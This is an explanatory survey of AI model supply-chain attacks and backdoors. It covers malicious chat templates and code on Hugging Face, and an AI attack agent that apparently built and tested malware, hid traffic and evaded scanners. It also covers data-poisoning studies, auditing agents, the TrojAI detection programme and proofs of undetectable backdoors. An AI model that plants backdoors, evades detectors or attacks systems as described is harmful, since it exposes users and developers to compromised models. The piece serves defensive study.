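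Hugging Face's own virus scan probably never read the larger model. The scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to Cornelißen. The larger model has nine billion weights, which take up 2.25 GB even at two bits per weight, and most people use four bits or more.

The malicious templates are harder to detect because they contain plain sentences and ordinary template logic. A scanner with a list of dangerous functions won't catch a sentence telling the model to start its reply in a certain way. Flagging every template that adds text would also flag the many harmless ones that add a default instruction. A scanner could compare each template with the one from the model's original developer, which would have exposed Mir2k's change. But people often edit templates for good reasons, so someone would have to review the differences.

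The hub's scanners only read files. Chatting with the models would have worked much better. Mir2k's command appeared in every reply, and "What is" must be one of the most common ways to begin a question, so a tester who asked a few ordinary questions and logged the full text that went into and came out of the model would have caught both campaigns.

Düzgün also found the malicious models without running anything. Local Model Watch reports that the scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights, or about 11 GB per repository. Düzgün downloaded only the beginning and end of each file and analysed 572,184 chat templates. Five malicious models remained after a manual check removed research samples and security tests.

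That is one GGUF repository in about 45,000. Even if a scanner caught all five, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.002% for half of its alarms to be correct. Manual review was therefore essential, and a hub that ran such a scan every day would also have to pay for manual review.

Local Model Watch marks the story as unconfirmed because it rests on one researcher's blog post and Hugging Face had not commented. But some evidence supports it. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content rules. Cornelißen also found a file on Ollama, another site that distributes models, with the same cryptographic fingerprint Düzgün had published for the timdedid model. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the repositories, that copy was still available and had 173 downloads.

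Düzgün has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks templates and looks for hidden data. Cornelißen had not tested it and advises users to read its code and run it in isolation, which is sensible because the tool was two days old. Users can also avoid the problem without a scanner by replacing the template in the file with one they supply, which llama.cpp and Ollama both allow. This would have stopped both campaigns, as long as users got the replacement from a source they trusted.

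### An AI agent that stole its own passwords

The models that JFrog found on 24 November came from an attacker who had automated most of the work. JFrog's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, attributes them with high confidence to ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running here on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A person whom JFrog could not identify set the task, and the agent built, uploaded and tested the models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives a detailed account.

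The incident began with a fake version of a small Llama model that had three ways of running the attacker's code. A configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which runs if the user has allowed the repository to supply code. The model also came with two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to escape its restricted engine. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default. Hugging Face's transformers library blocks the template, but some servers run templates without this protection.

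Once running, the code collected passwords, access keys and details of the machine. It uploaded this data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, which would look much like normal traffic from a machine that works with models. Most malware instead sends stolen data to a server that the attacker controls, and defenders can look for traffic to that server.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The malware worked, collecting the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list and publishing them on Hugging Face. The task list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server and a network of relays to hide the source of its traffic. The agent had tested the malware on a machine that held real secrets, a mistake a careless human could also make.

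The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how loading software handled them. Five hours after the first model, it published another, a fake Mistral model, from the same account under a new name. It had no weights or pickle files and relied on Python code alone, so a pickle scanner had nothing to detect. Hugging Face showed no warning. The code looked for particular folders and database settings, which suggests that the attacker was targeting a specific company's servers.

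Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The fake Mistral model was online for at most 19 hours, and the only stolen data JFrog found came from the agent itself.

The agent took five hours, while PickleScan's maintainers took 65 days to fix three flaws. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's ability, because the agent did not discover a new weakness. Letting a repository supply its own code is a documented feature, and the agent only had to drop the methods that scanners look for and keep the one they handle badly. But it made these changes without waiting for a human to study the results, and another agent could repeat the process under a new account name for very little money.

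ARTEX's blunder is also poor evidence that such agents are harmless. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face itself. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the system uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processed it, and reached internal databases and credentials. The system carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

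### The fake Qwen2 models

The campaign that Pluto Security uncovered was larger and lasted longer. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that it began in September 2026 and involved 31 repositories from seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small Qwen2 models for testing, to attract people who run models on servers whose powerful graphics processors are useful for mining cryptocurrency.

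As with the fake Mistral model, the victim had to let the repository run its own code. The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed mining software, disguised it as part of Linux, and restarted it whenever somebody stopped it. The script removed any mining software it found from other attackers. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access, so deleting the miner would not necessarily make the server safe.

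Pluto discovered the early repositories because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese model hub ModelScope removed the accounts. Within days the attacker created 19 more repositories. A later version could break out of the container, the isolated environment in which many servers run such software, and take over the host machine.

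Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners both missed the threat on Hugging Face. According to Antipov, they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code would do. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads. Hugging Face had blocked it by the time Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, but a copy under another account was still available.

Antipov does not give the day the attacker uploaded qwen2-tiny, so the model's exposure window is unknown. The whole campaign lasted at least four weeks, from September to 28 October, with a break of a few days after Hugging Face removed the first accounts.

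Unlike the November campaigns, this one is known to have reached real machines. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Its researchers also watched nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

### Exposure windows compared

An earlier malicious repository gathered downloads quickly. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, someone copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The fake was among the most popular repositories on the site and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The table compares it with the autumn campaigns and the imitation of Qwen that Ali and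 Case found in March.

| Models | Upload | First alarm | Removal | Downloads | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, two models | 22 and 24 November | 26 November | 27–28 November | 1,946 by 27 November | Düzgün |
| timdedid, three models | 21–22 November | 26 November | 27–28 November | 482 by 27 November | Düzgün |
| ARTEX, 13 repositories | 24 November | 24 November | 24 November | Unknown; no known victim | JFrog |
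| Fake Qwen2, 31 repositories | From September | Before the second wave; day unknown | In stages; one copy still up on 31 October | More than 32,000 | Pluto Security |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Unknown | 7 May | About 7 May | More than 200,000 | HiddenLayer |
| Imitation of Qwen | March | After three days | Within two days of the report | 108 at first alarm | Ali and Case |

Where the dates are clear, Hugging Face removed the models within about two days of the first alarm. In most of these cases, the models were online for longer before the alarm than after it, so faster detection would reduce the time they were available more than faster removal would.

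But the last two days can matter a lot. The five GGUF models gained 1,305 downloads, 46% of their total, between Düzgün's scan and the count on 28 November. They had gained about 300 a day before the scan. Afterwards they gained 926 in a single day, mostly for the Mir2k models, whose templates were malicious by then. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers or curious readers of the report, but blocking the models as soon as the scan flagged them and reviewing them afterwards would still have helped.

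Removing one repository also does not end a campaign. The Qwen2 attacker returned within days, the timdedid model survived on Ollama, and Mir2k had 12 more repositories ready to fill. Users are exposed while any copy is available, so the total exposure window is longer than any single row in the table shows.

The table can't give a detection rate for Hugging Face's scanners, because researchers publish the cases that scanners miss, and a malicious model caught within minutes of upload rarely makes the news.

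### Victims, undiscovered models and poisoned weights

The 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title are downloads, and as Cornelißen points out, nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. To be infected by a Mir2k model, a victim had to use Windows, have a copy with the malicious template, and run a strange command that appeared at the top of every answer. The number of infections could be a few dozen or none. In the Qwen2 campaign, the victim only had to load the model with outside code allowed, so a larger share of downloads probably led to infections.

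The number of malicious models is probably too low. Düzgün's scan covered the whole hub, but only 7% of its repositories had GGUF files, the format of all five malicious models. An attacker could poison the chat templates of models in other formats in the same way. The scan also took place on a single day, so it missed models that were already gone, such as the ARTEX repositories, which had disappeared two days earlier. Düzgün also showed in the lab that a GGUF file has other places to hide data, which future attackers may use.

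These attackers used scripts, templates and attached programs rather than poisoned weights, and two of the fake models had no weights at all. This is little evidence of how common poisoned weights are, because none of the investigations looked for them. Düzgün's scan was practical because it skipped the weights and read only the beginning and end of each file. EvilModel (2021), an older technique that Düzgün cites, alters weights to store malware in digits too small to affect the model much, not to teach the model a hidden behaviour.

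Attackers may also have little reason to poison weights while easier methods work. Training a backdoor into a model takes data, computing power and some skill, and the backdoor may not work reliably. Mir2k needed only a few lines of text, and fixed a weakness in them within nine hours. If scanners start to check templates and attached data, poisoned weights will become more attractive. A tool like gguf-radar would not help against them, because it cleans a file by removing the hidden data and replacing the template, and deliberately leaves the weights unchanged.

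## Screening training data for poison

An attacker who wants to poison a reputable developer's model usually has to get the poison into the developer's training data, which gives the developer a chance to remove it. If the developer removes it before training, the poison never affects the model's weights and the exposure window is zero.

### How a pipeline cleans its data

Developers already throw away most of the text they collect, mainly to improve the quality of the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion.

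The institute first removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents. Other developers also block sites for reasons closer to security. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a filter for known malicious domains, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes one for sites that spread Russian state propaganda.

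The institute's software next deduplicated the data by deleting exact copies, then near-copies, and finally repeated passages. Classifiers, small models trained on labelled examples, sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and scored their quality.

A language model picks up more of a document's meaning than a simple classifier does, but takes far more compute to run. The institute used Google's Gemma 3 to check the opening of each academic PDF for personal data, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs as a result. JoyAI's developers used versions of Qwen to score every document for accuracy, coherence, safety and other qualities.

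The steps in *Olmo 3* target spam, duplicates, low quality and private data, not poison, but some would still stop a clumsy attack. Deduplication would reduce a thousand copies of a poisoned page to one, and the symbol filter might remove gibberish. Neither would probably stop an attacker who writes many different pages in good English.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share hardly matters.

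Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model normally got about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

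The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. A developer therefore can't count on clean data to dilute the poison. Larger models are also trained on more of the web, which gives attackers more places to plant it.

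But gibberish is easy to teach, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a small Qwen3 model to make hidden tool calls. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no attempt with fewer than 750 examples succeeded.

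Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this on a model with 4 billion weights. When poison made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after that training. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so 250 is probably closer to a minimum than to the number a useful attack would need.

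### What a 99% filter would achieve

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents among a developer's billion clean ones. A filter that catches 99% of the poison and wrongly removes 0.1% of the clean documents would delete about 247 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. The two or three poisoned documents left are far too few for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

The million clean documents are a small loss, given that the Allen Institute discarded 96% of the data it started with. A developer can delete a web page without anyone checking it first, whereas a model flagged by a hub needs to be checked. Reviewing the deleted documents would be impractical anyway, because it would take about 17,000 hours at a minute each, and only about 1 in 4,000 would be poisoned.

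Deleting clean examples by mistake does more harm if they are concentrated in one subject or language. A filter that looks for strange strings might delete much of the data about computer security, or most of the text in a rare language. A developer who deletes flagged examples without inspecting them also never learns of an attack, and the attacker can try again.

A missed document can do more harm, because its effect is stored in the weights and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it. But the attack works only if enough documents get through. An attacker would have to plant about 25,000 documents for 250 to get past this filter. That is much harder than planting 250, but it may still be possible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

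All of this assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An adaptive attacker will write all 250 poisoned documents in a way that the filter misses, and the filter's detection rate could then fall from 99% to zero.

### Filters against subtler poison

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested several filters, including one that looked for words that were unusually common in the data and one that asked a language model to judge the examples. Both caught every example of a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word, but neither caught more than 6% of a subtler poison that looked like brief answers to ordinary questions. Telling the language model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted did not help much. The filters removed similar shares of clean data, so they did little better than chance against the subtler poison.

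However, that attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, so adding clean data would weaken it. Most of the datasets tested were entirely poisoned, which is more realistic for an attacker who supplies a whole dataset than for one who plants pages on the web.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar trouble finding 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. A language model used as a filter caught 4.1% of the poison, and fewer than 1 in 50 of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The best-scoring of the other filters caught 38.8%.

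Filters for captioned images have done better. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 datasets, while three earlier filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. Such filters can check whether a picture matches its caption, which is impossible with plain text.

Other filters compare new data with a small set that the developer trusts, but somebody has to screen that set too. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such filters, all of which failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned.

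In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026).

### Poison that works only in a mixture

A developer who doesn't trust filters could train a small model on a suspicious batch of data and see what it learns. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can fail.

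Their poisoned data consisted of 5,000 lists of numbers that a model, instructed to answer in German, wrote for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model trained on such lists can pick up the habits of the model that wrote them, but a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights trained on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the extra training was not the cause.

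Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task, which makes up more of each example, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers put this into a simple formula for *L*, the share of the habit that appears when a conversation contains the trigger:

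*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *N*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, *L* is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples of the same task are added. Adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) instead leaves *L* at 3%.

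The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained the same model on examples of gaming a grading rule, under a system prompt that asked for it. After training, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

A screen cannot detect the poison by reading each number list separately, and a trial run on the poisoned batch alone gives a clean result. The developer would have to test the final mixture, with the trigger included, and retest whenever the mixture changed, because adding clean data could make a previously harmless batch harmful.

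Nobody knows yet how far this extends. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and an image classifier on poison they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining. The German backdoor also needed about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a defence that doesn't require finding the poison. It would remove the templates and tags that distinguish one source from another, so that the model has less to use as a trigger.

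### An auditor with the data and both models

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can examine the training dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, that was given all three. The agent could read individual examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models and run Python. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt them to the attack it suspected, for instance by adding a possible trigger. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

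The test covered eight malicious fine-tunes based on earlier research and five harmless ones. One attack hid a backdoor, two taught the model to answer harmful requests in code, and another used ordinary data with 1% malicious examples mixed in. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, flagged nothing in most of the eight malicious datasets.

The agent audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. When it had all its tools and a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, it flagged the model in 90 of the 160 audits of malicious models (56.2%) and in 1 of the 100 audits of harmless models. The table shows how the detection rate varied with the tools available.

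| What the agent could use | Detection rate with no false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The last row shows that the headline figure of 56.2% depends on a single audit. If one more audit of a harmless model had scored 9, the false positive rate at that threshold would have been 2%, and raising the alarm only at a score of 10 would have caught 6.2% of the attacks.

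The 100 harmless audits also were repeated runs on only five models, so they measure the agent's consistency better than how it would treat a new model. An agent that wrongly flagged 45% of harmless models would still clear five in a row about one time in twenty. Egler and colleagues chose difficult harmless cases, which may make the agent look worse than it is. Some of its suspicions had merit, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

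The 56.2% is also an average over eight attacks, and an attacker would choose one that is hard for the agent to detect. The test still supports the claim that such an agent can catch attacks that moderation misses. With all its tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a newer model would probably do better.

If 1 in 1,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, about 1 in 19 alarms would be real at these error rates. That may be workable for a company, since an audit using only data and questions cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tune cost $120. When this simple audit was repeated ten times and another agent reviewed the results and investigated further, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%.

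### Should defenders look in the data or in the model?

Egler and colleagues' results favour inspecting the training data. The agent found almost nothing when it could only ask questions, because it did not know what to ask, whereas the trigger often appears in plain text in the training data. Souly and colleagues add that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can adapt the inspection afterwards. A developer who keeps the data can also search it again when somebody discovers a new kind of poison, and find out which models were trained on that poison.

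But some poison is easier to detect in the model's behaviour than in its training data. When Draganov and colleagues asked a model trained on their subtle poison about its preferences, a language model judge flagged something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the model showed the preference only in response to a trigger. They recommend combining records of where data came from, checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

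Most users cannot screen training data because they never see it. Outsiders can search the Allen Institute's training data, but models downloaded from a hub usually come without theirs. If the uploader is the attacker, nobody honest has screened the data, and any dataset published with the model may not be the one used to train it. These users have to examine the finished weights, for example by having AI models audit them or by looking for poisoned training text that the model has memorised and can leak.

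## The TrojAI programme and the theoretical limits of detection

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, spent several years testing whether researchers could find backdoors by examining finished models without access to the training data. It announced the programme, TrojAI, in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the tests and what the detectors could find.

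### How the sealed tests worked

NIST, the US standards agency, ran the tests in rounds, each on one type of model. The evaluators usually built several hundred models per round and put backdoors in about half of them. They published some with labels so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest on NIST's servers.

Each team sent NIST its detector as a software package. NIST ran it offline on the secret test models, and the detector returned a probability that each model had a backdoor. The results went on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, which allowed them to tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST held back more models to check for this. Keeping the test models secret also prevented researchers from inspecting them by hand, which mattered because IARPA wanted tools that work without an expert.

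The evaluators built 19,264 models in all, from networks with a few small layers to language models with nine billion weights. The main metric became the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Searching for the trigger

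Trigger inversion works backwards from an unwanted output to an input that causes it. For a model that classifies images, a typical search has five steps:

1. Take some clean images and choose a class that the attacker might want the model to output.
2. Put the same patch on every image.
3. Calculate which small change to the patch would move the model's answers towards the chosen class, and make that change.
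4. Repeat this many times, with a penalty for large patches.
5. Do the same for the other classes, and flag the model if one of them needs an unusually small patch.

Suppose *x* is an image, *p* is the pattern on the patch, and *m* is a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The model then sees

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*

and the search looks for the *m* and *p* that minimise

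error(*x*′, chosen class) + *λ* × size(*m*)

where *λ* sets the penalty for large patches. Almost any classifier will change its answer if the patch is large enough to hide the object. In a backdoored model a small patch is enough, because the attacker trained the model to respond to one.

The search is slow because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, are especially slow to check. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the TrojAI limit was ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising combinations of classes and image regions.

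Trigger inversion also raises false alarms. A clean model can learn shortcuts from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a small patch that exploits a shortcut looks much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans. Purdue's Ex-Ray tool checks whether a patch only adds features that already distinguish the two classes, and if so treats it as natural. This raised the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17–41%. But an attacker can also exploit a natural weakness, so a model that sets off this kind of false alarm is not necessarily safe.

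Text needs a different kind of search, because a word cannot change gradually into another the way a pixel can change colour. Purdue's PICCOLO replaces a word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them during the search. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, so it does not have to recover the exact trigger. PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models. Microsoft's more recent scanner narrows the search using training text that the model has memorised.

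For large language models, the Purdue team looked for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Its tool BAIT takes a set of harmless prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply. Normally, the rest of the reply depends on the prompt, but a model trained to recite a fixed sentence tends to finish that sentence once given its first token, whatever the prompt. BAIT flags a model that does this with enough confidence. In tests on 125 language models, most of which the team had fine-tuned itself, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other search methods.

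### Classifying models by their weights

The other approach examines the suspicious model's weights without ever running the model. Researchers collect models they know to be clean or backdoored and calculate statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values. They then train a small classifier on these labelled statistics to estimate the probability that a new model has a backdoor.

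This can work because a backdoor changes the weights even when no trigger is present. For example, if a trigger makes an image classifier label any picture "speed limit", the final layer has to map a very wide range of signals to that class. A team at the University of California, San Diego found that the weights leading to the attacker's class often have an unusually large sum.

One of the simplest detectors skips the statistics and uses the weights themselves. If *θ* is the list of a model's weights, it calculates

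probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*θ* + *b*))

and learns *w* and *b* from the labelled models. To avoid being swamped by millions of weights, it first selects the 25 most informative tensors and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

Two networks can behave identically with their neurons in a different order, but a detector that compares them weight by weight will find large differences. Sorting the weights in each tensor by size raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch. In models fine-tuned from a shared parent, the neurons already line up, so sorting discards useful information. It lowered the AUC for one such group from 1.00 to 0.80.

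Weight classifiers can be very fast. One took about ten minutes to check all the models in a round on PDF malware detectors, though it took 34 hours on a round of object detectors. The main drawback of weight classifiers is that they need labelled examples. The first TrojAI round supplied 1,000, but a company that wants to check a new kind of model would have to build its own. The method also becomes less accurate as models grow, because an attacker can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes.

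### Where the detectors did well and badly

The table gives the size of eleven rounds and the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach. The last column follows their grouping, so it includes some detectors that measure how a model reacts to its inputs without reconstructing a trigger, such as the one for agents in a simulated grid.

| Round | Type of model | Models built | In the test set | Weight classifier | Trigger inversion |
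|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,200 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers for text | 2,664 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 840 | 360 | – | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 432 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 720 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 486 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
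| July 2023 | Agents in a simulated grid | 714 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 360 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 360 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 144 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 24 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Most of these AUCs are high, but a high AUC does not guarantee a usable detection rate when backdoors are rare. If a scanner's scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a detection rate of 37% at a false positive rate of 1%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, roughly what a hub with one poisoned model in 10,000 would need, the detection rate is about 4%.

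The perfect score for language models is the least informative in the table, because the test set had only 12 models. The backdoors were also easy to find. Their triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and fine-tuning had reinforced these so strongly that they appeared in the models' output. After the word "mercury", one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

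The evaluators therefore made the next backdoors subtler. In a set of 147 language models from October 2024, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the backdoored models responded to it by answering the user's question and then advertising an invented product. They could write a new advertisement to suit each question, so a tool like BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem. They call traditional detection methods obsolete for these models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and the newest triggers are too subtle. TrojAI was also slow to start on language models, since its teams could begin that work only after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the first language model round came 14 months later.

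### Backdoors of a kind the detector has not met

The final report concludes that detection methods transfer poorly between domains. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and each new domain took the teams a lot of work even when the basic idea stayed the same.

Within a domain the results were mixed. The detector for simulated agents, from the research institute SRI International, scored 0.98 without any adjustment in a new environment with a different kind of trigger. The classifier that uses raw weights did much worse when the models became more varied. Its AUC on object detectors fell from 0.96 in August 2022 to 0.52 in February 2023, even though it could train on examples from the new round. The earlier round used one dataset and two model designs, and the later one used several datasets and more designs.

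An adaptive attacker can make transfer even harder. TrojAI researchers tested this by developing GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that inputs close to the trigger do little to guide a search towards it. GRASP evaded trigger inversion without weakening the backdoor.

The programme also tried its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. This is mildly reassuring, but detectors that transfer poorly could easily have missed an unfamiliar backdoor.

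### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors would not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. "Undetectable" means that no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

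In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

The black-box result is about a tester who can send inputs to the model and see its answers but cannot look inside. It covers every classifier, however it was trained, and assumes only that secure digital signatures are possible. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer, and otherwise the answer is unchanged.

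A tester without the secret key cannot forge a signature, and so cannot find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Trigger inversion would fail even with full access to the model, because the weights contain only the public key. But a tester who can see the weights might notice the signature checker, which this construction does not hide.

The white-box result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. The main proof concerns networks with one hidden layer that use a method called random Fourier features. The first layer's weights *g*ᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The model's answer is

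*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ × cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

The attacker uses the right training data and follows the training procedure, but rigs the random numbers so that, for a secret key *k*, every *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the model gives the opposite answer. Telling the rigged numbers from unrigged ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are the basis of much modern cryptography.

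A similar proof covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. It assumes that no efficient method can find a planted clique, a group of points in a large random graph that someone has secretly connected to one another. A weight classifier would do no better than chance against either construction.

Anyone who sees a single input before and after the change that triggers a white-box backdoor can subtract one version from the other to get the key, and can then use the backdoor too. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

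### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They prove that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that the backdoors attackers are likely to use are undetectable. The TrojAI scores show that ordinary backdoors do leave traces. The white-box proofs also require a random first layer that stays fixed, whereas modern language models have many layers and training changes all of them. The researchers call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

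*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that backdoors made by poisoning data also have a limit of their own. An attacker usually poisons data by adding some inputs that contain the trigger and some that do not, each paired with the response the attacker wants. If the backdoor works, the model has learned to recognise the trigger from these examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn to recognise it too, so this kind of poisoning cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

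Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on the number at a single position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both the attacker and the defender stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

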